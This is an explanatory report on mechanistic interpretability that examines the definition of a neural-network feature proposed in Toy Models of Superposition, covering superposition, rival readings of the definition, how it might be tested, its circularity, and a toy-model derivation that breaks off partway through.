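# Defining a feature as what a large enough neural network would give its own neuron

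## What is the definition, and what was it meant to do?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers in the field try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network stand for, and they call those things "features". A feature might be a curve in an image, a dog's snout, or the mention of a particular person in a text. There is no agreed definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, makes one well-known proposal, which is roughly that a feature is whatever a large enough network would give a neuron of its own. The definition refers to a hypothetical larger network because the neurons of real networks often don't stand for one thing.

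### Neurons and special directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each entry, and usually passes every entry through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. If a layer has 1,000 activations, each input to the network corresponds to a point in a 1,000-dimensional space.

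Elhage and colleagues assume that features correspond to directions in this space. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The step from feature strengths to activations is therefore linear, but the features may be complicated functions of the input.

In some layers, the network's architecture doesn't favor the coordinate axes over any other directions. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode words in a language model, are the standard example. If you apply any invertible matrix to every embedding, and its inverse to the weights that multiply the embeddings, the network computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate now holds something different. So there is no reason to expect coordinate 17 of an embedding to mean anything by itself. The same is true of a transformer's residual stream, the running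 total to which each layer adds its output.

A nonlinearity that acts on each entry separately changes this. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating the vector 90 degrees anticlockwise, applying ReLU and rotating it back gives (1, −1). Rotation now changes what the network computes, so the axes are special. Such a layer has a "privileged basis", and Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word "neuron" for a coordinate in a layer of this kind. Convolutional image networks have neurons in this sense, and so do the MLP blocks of transformers, which apply a nonlinearity at each position in the text. A privileged basis creates some pressure during training for features to line up with neurons, but does not guarantee that they will.

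### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked at images optimised to excite the neuron and found whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle quality that all of them share. An introductory explainer, *What are polysemantic neurons*, considers whether the neuron responds to "sleekness", but snakes and ferrets, which are also sleek, don't excite it.

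A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several. Polysemantic neurons get in the way of understanding a network one neuron at a time. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually.

The leading explanation is superposition, a term Olah and colleagues used for something they saw elsewhere in InceptionV1. One of its middle layers contains a neuron that detects cars by their windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no pure car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since the earlier layer had already separated cars from dogs, the mixing can't be a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues think the mixing saves neurons for more important tasks and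 does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too, which is called interference. Sparse features are rarely active, so they seldom interfere with each other, and a nonlinearity can filter out small amounts of interference. Once there are more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features. The reverse inference, from polysemantic neurons to superposition, is weaker. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still class superposition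 in large language models as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes.

If superposition is the right explanation, the features are still present in the activations but don't line up with individual neurons, and one can search for their directions after training. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations. Its middle layer is usually much wider than the activations, and training keeps all but a few of that layer's units at zero for any given input. Each unit, or latent, has a direction, and the rebuilt activations are a weighted sum of the active latents' directions (plus a constant). The full set of directions is called the dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Templeton and colleagues studied a dictionary of about one million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models.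 For 82% of the latents in a random sample, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3, so the dictionary was clearly more than a relabelled list of neurons. Its latents may still not be the network's features, because, as Barez and colleagues note, the method can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

### The definition and the two alternatives

Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have a definition that they were confident about. They considered three.

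One candidate definition counted any function of the input as a feature. The glossary of *Zoom In* had already given a similar definition, "a scalar function of the input", meaning any rule that assigns a number to each input. But suppose one function measures how strongly an image shows a cat, and another how strongly it shows a car. Their sum and difference are also functions of the input, and anyone who has both can recover the original pair by adding, subtracting and halving. The definition therefore gives no reason to prefer cat and car to cat+car and cat−car. Elhage and colleagues think there is a reason, because cat and car seem to be basic units for reasoning about the data, and units like them form reliably across networks.

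Another option was to define features as the concepts in the input that humans can understand. This fit every example that had motivated the word, but it would exclude whatever we do not understand yet. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold. If it discovers an important chemical structure, that structure may well mean nothing to us at first. On a smaller scale, some neurons in InceptionV1 did confuse Olah and colleagues, who later worked out that the neurons respond to fine-grained patterns on one side and coarse ones on the other, apparently as a cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. Under this definition, these detectors would not have counted as features until the researchers understood them.

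The definition that Elhage and colleagues had in mind when they wrote the paper avoids both problems. A feature is a property of the input that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". This doesn't depend on human understanding. It also excludes mixtures, provided that the large network has a neuron for cat and a neuron for car but none for their sum. Referring to neurons makes this possible, where the bare idea of a function did not, because a privileged basis distinguishes some directions from the rest. The definition can't rely on the neurons of just any network, because InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which would make the mixture a feature. The idea is that a much larger network would have less need to share neurons because they would be less scarce.

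Their example is the curve detector. Olah and colleagues had found curve-detecting neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image networks with different designs. In the layer of InceptionV1 they studied most closely, these neurons respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. The evidence that they detect curves is unusually good. Images optimised to excite them consist of curves. When a picture that excites one of them is rotated, that neuron's response fades and the neuron for the next orientation responds instead. Olah and colleagues also set the weights by hand, following their account of how the detectors work, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

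Still, they acknowledged that some rare stimulus other than curves might also excite the curve detectors, and that their evidence for the same features forming across networks was anecdotal. The 2022 definition uses the word "reliably" to make this suspected regularity part of what a feature is. Curve detectors support the definition for one family of simple visual features, in a handful of networks.

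For properties that researchers have seen only in polysemantic neurons, the definition relies on the expectation, which the paper calls a "hope", that a large enough network would give each one its own neuron. If this is right, cat faces and car fronts, which share a neuron in InceptionV1, would have separate neurons in such a network. A footnote explains what counts as large enough and adds that even very large networks may keep many of their features in superposition.

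Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the definition is "slightly circular" but didn't say where the circularity lies. It is probably in the word "dedicate". To judge that a neuron is dedicated to only one property, we must already know what counts as one property, which is what the definition should tell us. For example, a neuron in InceptionV1 responds to dog heads at any angle. The network builds it from two separate pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Olah and colleagues treat this neuron as representing a genuine feature with several cases, and the cat-and-car neuron as a mix of unrelated things. Most people would agree, but they would be relying on their own sense of what belongs together.

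The paper also says that its authors "aren't overly attached" to the definition and that it is probably important not to commit to one too early. It cites *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, which describes how mathematicians revise their definitions when they find counterexamples.

### What the definition does in the paper

A definition held this loosely might seem dispensable, but the experiments lean on it. To show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, one has to know what the features are, and for a real network nobody has the list. Elhage and colleagues therefore invented data for which the list is known. Each input is a vector x of n numbers, and each number is one feature. It is zero with probability S, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. They describe this vector as the activations of an "idealized,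 disentangled larger model", in which every feature sits exactly on one neuron. A small network then compresses x into a vector h of m numbers, with m smaller than n, and reconstructs it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the weight matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller space, and b is a vector of learned constants. A feature whose column is at right angles to all the others has a dimension to itself. If columns are not at right angles to each other, their features are in superposition. Training can produce either outcome, depending on how sparse the features are and how much each one matters to the loss.

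The definition is built into the experiments as an assumption. Every feature has its own neuron in a larger network by construction, and the experiments show what happens to those features in a smaller one. They cannot show that a larger version of a real network, if someone trained one, would come to look like x. This isn't a flaw, since the experiments were meant to demonstrate that superposition occurs at all, but it means their success is not evidence for the definition.

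Elhage and colleagues also use the imagined network to describe real ones, which they hypothesise are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If so, interpretability has a definite goal, which is to unfold a network's activations into those of the larger network it approximates. They connect this to safety because a complete list of a model's features would greatly help someone trying to rule out that it will deceive its users. Listing the neurons would be enough if each one represented a single feature. Superposition means the list has to be found another way, but the definition specifies, in principle, what it should include.

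### Later versions

Later texts have restated the idea in several forms, most of them looser than the original. The explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* uses the same counterfactual when it introduces superposed features as ones that "might each otherwise have had their own neuron". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes polysemantic networks as compressed versions of hypothetical larger ones with a single concept per neuron, and draws an alternative definition of features from that picture. Its main definition describes features as the basic units of a network's representations, which do not break down into simpler independent factors, and mentions no larger network.

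Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, revisited the definition with Viégas in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024). They paraphrase it as what an infinitely large network "might devote a single neuron to". This changes "sufficiently" to "infinitely", which moves the claim from some finite network to one that nobody can build, and "will reliably" to "might", which drops the requirement that this happen reliably. They call this the most abstract of the three approaches and say that the literature has no consensus definition. They prefer to think of a feature as a unit of data that is useful for later computation. That includes features of the output, such as an instruction to open the mouth, whereas the 2022 wording covers only properties of the input.

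Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the activation space of the network under study that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects it. Their definition does not refer to a larger network. A researcher can test for such a feature directly by changing the activations and watching what the network does. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, quote the 2022 definition unchanged and say that it needs further elaboration because we do not know when a network is "sufficiently large". For their own measurements, they instead treat features as directions in activation space.

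## What does the definition claim about the larger network, and how could the claim be tested?

The words "sufficiently large" leave the size open. Elhage and colleagues admit in a footnote that the definition is "trickier than it seems". They write that something is a feature if there is a network size at which it gets a dedicated neuron, and they liken this to the "epsilon-delta" definitions that mathematicians use for limits. You pick the feature first and then look for a size large enough to give it a dedicated neuron, so a less important feature may need a much larger network.

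So no single network has to have a neuron for every feature. Suppose there are infinitely many features, ranked by importance. Suppose a network with N neurons gives one neuron each to the N/2 most important features and makes the rest share the remaining neurons. Feature number 1,000 then gets its own neuron once N reaches 2,000. Every feature eventually gets one as N grows, but any finite network leaves infinitely many features without their own neuron. Elhage and colleagues can therefore expect each feature to get a neuron eventually, provided that features differ in importance, and also expect arbitrarily large networks to keep a large fraction of their features in superposition. Listing all the features would require going through networks of every size.

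### Four readings

Let D(f, N) stand for the statement "networks of width N, trained in a certain way, reliably have a neuron dedicated to f", where width is the number of neurons in the layer. The definition then has at least four readings, which Elhage and colleagues do not separate:

- Some size: f is a feature if D(f, N) holds for at least one N.
- Every larger size: f is a feature if there is a threshold beyond which D(f, N) holds for every N.
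- Stated size: f is a feature if D(f, N) holds for one particular N that someone names in advance, such as 100,000.
- Simulated network: f is a feature of a given network if it is a coordinate of the larger, idealised network that the given one approximates.

Taken literally, the footnote gives the some-size reading. Its example fits the every-larger-size reading better, since Elhage and colleagues count curve detectors as features because they appear across a range of networks above some minimal size. The comparison with limits also supports that reading, since a sequence has a limit only if it stays close to that limit from some point on. The paper does not give the stated-size reading, but an experimenter would need something like it.

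The simulated-network reading is based on the paper's hypothesis that a network noisily simulates a larger one, which would represent "the exact same features but with no interference". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Anthropic, uses the same picture. Nobody trains this larger network. The picture may not even describe how the smaller network works, since *Towards Monosemanticity* takes no position on whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact.

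An invented example shows how much the readings can differ. Image networks of three widths are all trained the same way. At width 10, they reliably have a neuron for dogs of any kind. At width 100, they have neurons for poodles, beagles and other breeds but none for dogs in general. At width 1,000, they have both kinds of neuron.

| Reading | Is "dog" a feature? | Is "poodle" a feature? |
|---|---|---|
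| Some size | Yes, because of width 10 | Yes, because of width 100 |
| Every larger size | Unknown, but any threshold must lie above 100 | Unknown, but the threshold could be 100 or lower |
| Stated size, 100 | No | Yes |
| Stated size, 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated network, for a network of width 10 | Probably, since it already has the neuron | Only if the network tells poodles from other dogs |

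The networks of width 100 have neurons for dog breeds but none for "dog". They can still recognise dogs, because the next layer can add up the breed neurons, so "dog" is still a direction in the activations, made of several neurons. But cat+car was supposed to be ruled out because networks have neurons only for its parts. Someone who looked only at width 100 would have to rule out "dog" for the same reason.

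### What stays the same as the network grows

D(f, N) contains the phrase "trained in a certain way", and the 2022 wording doesn't specify which way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a counterfactual question as one about what would have happened under a different intervention, with all other external factors held fixed, and applies this to the output of one network. This is harder to apply to a network's width, because some of the other factors can't all stay fixed. Training computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of training examples, so if you widen a network, you can keep the number of examples or the amount of computation the same, but not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* has a simpler example of the same difficulty. If I suppose that I had struck a match in a room that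 is in fact dark, I can keep the fact that the room is dark or the fact that it is dark only if I did not strike the match, but I can't keep both.

What ends up on a neuron depends partly on the training data. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, point out that the 2022 experiments covered only unlimited data. They trained the same toy models on limited datasets and report that models which overfit store individual data points, rather than features, in superposition. They also consider a network that memorises text by dedicating one neuron to each sequence, which they dismiss as extremely inefficient. Inefficiency matters less, however, when neurons are plentiful. If the dataset stays the same while the width grows without limit, some network might dedicate a neuron to a single training sentence, and the some-size reading would make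 that sentence a feature. The obvious remedy is to let the data grow with the network, but then the data are no longer fixed.

The training objective matters too. Language models learn to assign high probability to the correct next word, and Bricken and colleagues argue that this generally favours neurons with several meanings, even where superposition is impossible. They think the squared-error objective used in the toy models may not have this effect. So a feature that gets its own neuron under one objective might never get one under another, however wide the network is. Depth and training length could also affect the result. A deeper network might form "dog" at a different layer, or build it from intermediate properties that a shallow network skips, and a neuron that appears early in training may be gone by the end. The definition must also specify the nonlinearity, because a network without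 one has no neurons in the relevant sense.

The definition is still usable, but what counts as a feature depends on the data and the training method, so a claim about features is incomplete until someone specifies both.

### What a finite number of networks can show

The word "reliably" makes D(f, N) a statistical claim. If we train ten networks of width 1,000 from different random starting weights and all ten have a dog neuron, that is good evidence for D(dog, 1,000). The minimum number out of ten that would be enough is a matter of convention.

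Under the some-size reading, that one result is enough to show that "dog" is a feature. However many widths you test without finding a dog neuron, you can't rule the feature out, because a larger network might still have one.

The every-larger-size reading is harder to test, because no finite set of networks can confirm or refute it. A neuron that appears in every network up to width one million could disappear at two million, and one that is missing up to one million could appear at two million and stay. Naming the threshold makes the claim possible to refute. For example, "Dog gets a neuron at every width from 500 up" is false if the neuron is reliably missing at width 800, but finding the neuron at every width tested would not prove the claim.

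If the definition states a size, experimenters can get a yes or a no, as long as they have the resources to train networks of that size. But the number is arbitrary. Nothing about dogs makes 100,000 a better width than 200,000, and in the invented example the answer for "dog" is no at a width of 100 and yes at 1,000.

Under the simulated-network reading, there is no larger network to inspect, so the evidence has to come from the small one. Bricken and colleagues consider a decomposition of a layer useful if researchers can interpret when each feature is active, if they can interpret its effects on later layers in a way that agrees with this, and if the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. These are sensible tests, but two different decompositions might both pass them, and passing doesn't show that any trained network would have these features as neurons.

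A mathematical proof could cover every network width at once, which no set of experiments can do. The proof would hold only for models simple enough to analyse.

This explains why, in the footnote, Elhage and colleagues call the definition helpful for curve detectors but unhelpful for features that we only hypothesise about or observe in superposition, which they say is the much more common case. Researchers already have networks in which curve detectors are neurons, but for a feature in superposition they have only a direction in some network and a prediction about networks that nobody has trained. Under the some-size reading that prediction can't fail, so the definition can't rule out a bad candidate, such as a direction that a researcher suspects is just a mixture.

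This case is common. Elhage and colleagues observe that large language models have information about quite obscure people, and presumably about more such people than they have neurons. If each of those people is a feature, most of them have no neuron of their own in any existing language model.

### Recognising the same feature in two networks

Suppose someone trains the larger network and finds a neuron that seems to match a direction representing some property in the small one. Deciding whether the neuron and the direction represent the same property takes some care. We can't measure the angle between them, because the two networks' activations are lists of different lengths with no coordinates in common.

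You can run both networks on the same inputs and see whether the two responses rise and fall together, but rare properties can make this comparison misleading. Suppose dogs appear in 1% of images and poodles in 0.1%. A perfect dog detector and a perfect poodle detector then agree on 99.1% of images, nearly always because neither responds. Their correlation, only about 0.31, is more informative, but it depends on the collection of images and would be about 0.71 if half of the dogs were poodles. So a correlation just above the 0.3 cutoff that Templeton and colleagues used would not show that two units match. A fair comparison needs images that separate the property from similar ones, such as plenty of dogs that aren't poodles.

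Even if the direction in the small network and the neuron in the large one respond similarly, the networks may use the information differently. Bricken and colleagues ask for effects as well as causes when they interpret a single network, and the same two checks can be used to compare two networks. Raising the activation along the direction should change the small network's output in much the same way that raising the neuron's activation changes the large network's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), ranks claims about features on six levels, with the claim that a property can be read off the activations near the bottom and an explanation of the network's computation at the top. A successful readout or a correlation between two responses supports only a weaker claim, while claims near the top require intervening on the feature and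 measuring what changes.

The test has to compare the direction with one neuron at a time, allowing for little more than a change of scale. If we instead trained a translator from one network's activations to the other's and looked for the feature in the translation, the translator could construct the feature itself. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites a 2025 result about causal abstraction, a method that looks for parts of a network which behave, under intervention, like the variables of a simpler causal model. If the class of permitted maps between the network and the causal model is powerful enough, the method can find any feature in any model. Even a simple weighted sum allows too much freedom. At width 100, a weighted sum of breed neurons matches "dog" very well, but that doesn't show that there is a dog neuron.

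Then there is the matter of whether the neuron is dedicated. In the toy models a natural measure is a feature's dimensionality, which Göring and colleagues describe as how much of a hidden dimension belongs to that feature. For feature i it is

dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction, Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. If Wᵢ is at right angles to all the others, dᵢ is 1. If two features of equal length point in opposite directions and overlap with nothing else, each has a dimensionality of 1/2. Göring and colleagues caution that there is no standard way to carry the measure over from the toy models to ordinary networks. When they tried one, the results depended heavily on training settings, such as a factor that rescales the network's output.

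A feature can have a dimension to itself without having a neuron to itself. Two features in a two-neuron layer could have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are at right angles, so both features have a dimensionality of 1, but each neuron's value depends on both features. Shi and colleagues make the general point that a rotation can make neurons polysemantic while the feature directions stay at right angles. For that reason, they define superposition by the directions and how well a decoder can read them. The 2022 definition of a feature can't be stated that way, because it is about neurons.

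### An experiment

Subject to these cautions, an experiment could partly test the definition by testing its stated-size reading, which is the only reading that could be confirmed or refuted by training networks.

1. Train ten networks at each of several widths, say 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 neurons in the layer of interest. Keep the architecture and the objective the same, use enough data to prevent memorisation, and decide beforehand how training length will change with width.
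2. In the smallest networks, pick a few hundred directions that seem to stand for one property but don't line up with any neuron. Add two sets of decoys: sums of properties that seem unrelated, like cat+car, and random directions.
3. Before looking at the larger networks, write down what will count as a match with a single neuron, both in its responses to inputs and in its effects on the output. Say how many of the ten networks must have the neuron, and at what width.
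4. Look for the neurons.

The random directions are an important comparison because the best match for any candidate will tend to improve with width by chance alone. A layer of 32,000 neurons offers 64 times as many chances of a match as a layer of 500. The interesting result would be that the candidates gain neurons faster than the random directions do.

If candidates and mixtures gained neurons equally often, the definition would fail at its purpose, at least at these sizes. If neither gained any, the stated-size claim would be false, but the some-size claim could still be true. If some candidates had neurons at 2,000 and lost them by 8,000, as "dog" does in the invented example, a defender of the every-larger-size reading would have to raise the threshold. Step 2 is a weakness in the design because somebody has to decide which directions seem to stand for one property and which sums are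 of unrelated things.

### Circularity

That decision introduces the circularity. A neuron that responds to cats and to cars can be described as having two meanings, or as being dedicated to one, "cat-or-car". Any neuron can be described as dedicated in this way, because everything it responds to can be combined into a single property of the input, however complicated. Without a prior way of counting features, every neuron in every network is dedicated to something, and the definition moves back towards counting any function of the input as a feature.

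A reader makes a related complaint in an online forum question, *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?* The reader grants that the definition avoids a human-centred bias but objects that it "just begs the question" of what a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. The objection is more that the definition gives no examples than that it is circular. A definition can be sound without telling you which things satisfy it, so this objection is weaker than the cat-or-car problem.

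*Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives reason to doubt that one can count a network's features simply by looking inside it. Its example is a network that sorts pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, tested on twenty pictures. One layer could equally be described as containing two features (colour and shape), four (one for each kind of object) or twenty (one for each picture). Each description accounts for the network's behaviour on those pictures. A neuron that responds only to blue eggs has one meaning in the four-feature description and combines two in the description by colour and shape.

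A defender's best reply is probably to point to the word "reliably" in the definition, though this only partly solves the problem. If the cat-and-car neuron is an accident of one training run, another run will pair cats with something else. One can then exclude "cat-or-car" without counting its meanings, because no neuron with that pattern of responses keeps appearing. This doesn't need a prior list of features, but it does need a way to tell that two neurons respond alike, which is the matching problem again.

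How well recurrence across training runs separates features from mixtures depends on whether mixtures are accidents. Sharing a neuron does least harm when the two things seldom appear together, and how often they do is a fact about the data, the same in every run. Networks might therefore repeatedly assign the same pairs to one neuron. Some tasks would also give "cat-or-car" a good reason to recur, for instance if the network had to sound an alarm at either one. The definition would then make it a feature, which may be right for that network, but this means that what counts as a mixture depends on the task. Recurrence can also fail to pick out a natural concept. In the invented example, "dog" always appears at width 10 and is reliably absent at width 100.

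There is some evidence from a different setting that features recur. Bricken and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on different language models tend to learn similar latents. Anthropic's summary of that work, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, calls them "largely universal" between models. Bricken and colleagues take this to suggest that features have some existence beyond individual networks. But the latents are directions, and most don't correspond to single neurons, so the finding supports the word "reliably" more than the rest of the definition.

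The main definition that Bereska and Gavves use requires that a feature cannot be disentangled into simpler, distinct factors. This rules out "cat-or-car", but it may also rule out "dog", which divides into breeds, and the dog-head detector in InceptionV1, which has left-facing and right-facing cases. The definition needs a standard of simplicity that stops the division at the right point, so it replaces the problem of deciding what counts as "one property" with the similar problem of deciding what counts as a "simpler factor".

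### When the test changes the thing tested

Philosophers have met a similar problem with dispositions. Calling a glass fragile seems to mean that it would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simple version of this idea, that an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C held. Neither Elhage and colleagues nor these philosophers compare dispositions with features of neural networks, so the application to the definition below is this report's own analysis.

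The simple version can give the wrong answer when C itself changes the object. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to an "electro-fink", a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, so it is live according to the simple analysis, but it is actually dead. The device can also work in reverse, switching off a live wire whenever something is about to touch it. R. K. Shope had already named the general mistake the conditional fallacy in 1978. The mistake is, roughly, to ignore that the truth of the analysed statement may depend on whether the condition holds.

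Adding neurons is a condition of this kind, because a wider network may learn different things. In the invented example, a network of width 10 represents dogs, since it has a neuron for them, but a network of width 100 would have breed neurons and no dog neuron. This case is like the reversed device, while "poodle" may be like the ordinary one. The network of width 10 might not distinguish poodles from other dogs at all, even though the network of width 100 would. It would then be wrong to conclude that the smaller network represents poodles in superposition, just as it would be wrong to call the dead wire live.

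Strictly, the definition only determines which properties are features, not which networks represent them. "Poodle" can be a feature that the small network lacks, without contradiction. A problem arises when researchers use the definition to describe what is hidden inside a particular network, and this use is what makes the definition interesting for the study of superposition.

The cases also differ in that Martin's wire is the same wire before and after the touch, whereas networks of different widths are separate objects, each trained from scratch. So one could say that the disposition is a tendency of the data and the training method to produce dog neurons in wide networks. Widening the network doesn't change the data, so the fallacy disappears. But features then belong to the dataset and the training method, and facts about features no longer determine what any given network represents.

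An argument by the philosopher David Lewis shows why that drawback is serious. In *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997), a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but it is an exact duplicate of other glasses from the same production line that are fragile, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too. Suppose two datasets differ only in some rare breeds of dog. Small networks trained on them might end up with identical weights, because neither has room for the rare breeds, while wider networks develop a dog neuron on only one of the datasets. If a small network's features depended on what wider networks learn from the same data, the two small networks would represent different things despite having identical weights, which is hard to accept for anyone who wants to know what a network is computing.

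Some philosophers accept the corresponding result for dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen hold that a glass wrapped in packing material is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. A defender of the 2022 definition could similarly say that "dog" gets a neuron when certain pressures are absent. Language models may well be under such a pressure, if Bricken and colleagues are right that the models' training objective keeps neurons shared. But the list of pressures to exclude could become long, and a defender would be tempted to add to it each time a favoured feature failed to get its neuron.

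Lewis prefers to repair the analysis. A fragile glass has some property that causes it to break when struck, and the sorcerer's spell removes that property. Lewis therefore asks what would happen if the glass were struck and kept the property for long enough. The equivalent question for a network is what would happen if it had more neurons but still computed what it computes now. This rules out training a new network from scratch and leads to the simulated-network reading, in which the larger network has the same features as the small one. A sparse autoencoder comes close to this because it adds units while leaving the network unchanged.

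## When does theory say that a feature gets a neuron of its own?

The toy model from the 2022 paper is simple enough for a mathematical argument that covers every width. It compresses n feature values into m dimensions and reconstructs them. In one line,

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to make this loss as small as possible:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The outer sum runs over the training examples and the inner sum over the features. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight that Elhage and colleagues fix in advance. If one feature has ten times the importance of another, the same error on the more important feature adds ten times as much to the loss.

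The network can also ignore a feature, neither giving it its own dimension nor putting it in superposition. The feature's column in W then shrinks to zero, and the network outputs a constant for it. One of the paper's examples has five features of varying importance and only two dimensions. When the features are dense, the two most important ones get a dimension each and the network ignores the other three. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features form two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions along one line. At 90%, all five form a pentagon. So even the most important features lose their own dimensions once features are sparse enough.

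### Feature benefit and interference

It helps to start with a network that has no ReLU. Adapting earlier work on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues write its loss as roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum is about "feature benefit", because it shrinks as the network represents more features. The second sum is interference. With two features and one dimension, W = (1, 0) stores only the first feature and costs I₂. W = (1, −1) stores both in opposite directions and costs I₁ + I₂, which is worse. A linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

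The ReLU removes some of the interference. Suppose W = (1, −1) and only feature 1 is active. The second output receives −x₁, and the ReLU turns this into the correct value, zero. The remaining errors come from inputs where both features are active, which are rare if the features are sparse. Shi and colleagues calculate that for features that are either on or off, the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the explained share approaches 100% as the features get rarer.

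### Two features in one dimension

A short derivation gives the exact point at which sharing becomes worthwhile. Suppose two features are active independently, each with probability p (1 − S in the earlier notation), and that an active feature's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

If the network ignores feature 2, it reconstructs feature 1 perfectly and its best constant guess for feature 2 is the mean, p/2. The expected squared error is then the variance of feature 2. The mean of x₂² is p/3, so the variance is p/3 − p²/4 and the cost is

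I₂ (p/3 − p²/4)

If the network stores both features in opposite directions, with b = 0, the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are correct unless both features are active. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random values averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the cost is

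(I₁ + I₂) p²/6

Sharing wins if the second cost is lower than the first. Writing r for the importance ratio I₂/I₁ and simplifying gives

r > 2p/(4 − 5p)

At p = 0.01 the threshold is about 0.005, so feature 2 is worth storing even if it is only about 1/200 as important as feature 1. By symmetry, the network should drop feature 1 and give feature 2 the whole dimension when r is above (4 − 5p)/(2p), which is 197.5 at p = 0.01. Superposition is best between these two thresholds. The range narrows as features become denser. It runs from 0.67 to 1.5 at p = 0.5 and shrinks to a single point at p = 4/7. For larger p, the more important feature always gets the dimension.

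Elhage and colleagues plotted this competition as a phase diagram, with sparsity on one axis and the relative importance of the second feature, from 0.1 to 10, on the other. They trained ten networks for each point and discarded the one with the highest loss. A second diagram shows which of the same three arrangements has the lowest loss in theory. Both diagrams have a region for each arrangement, and the best arrangement changes abruptly at the boundaries. The formula above implies that superposition has the lowest loss at every plotted importance once p falls below 0.16.

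The thresholds compare only three arrangements, though, and the best weights may lie between them. Tom McGrath of DeepMind gave an exact solution for the case without b in a comment published with the paper. He found that the best weights can change smoothly between ignoring a feature and sharing, which explains a blurry region in the trained diagram. He also found that when features are dense and both matter, the two weights can be nearly equal, a fourth outcome in which the network confuses the features with each other.

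### A long list of features

The footnote to the 2022 definition expects any given feature to get its own neuron eventually, provided that the importance curve isn't flat. The earlier example of how this can leave many features in superposition simply assumed that half of the neurons are dedicated. Extending the calculation for two features gives a way to derive the share. The extension is an illustration rather than a published result, and it assumes that:

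- there is a fixed and very long list of features, and the k-th has importance 1/k
- each feature is active independently with probability 0.01, with values distributed as before
- a dimension can hold one feature or an opposite pair, and nothing else
- training finds the cheapest arrangement.

Suppose the network has m dimensions and gives d of them to single features. The remaining m − d dimensions each hold a pair of features, so the network stores 2m − d features and leaves out the rest. The most important features should get dimensions of their own. How the other stored features are paired doesn't matter, because the loss from a pair depends only on the sum of the two importances.

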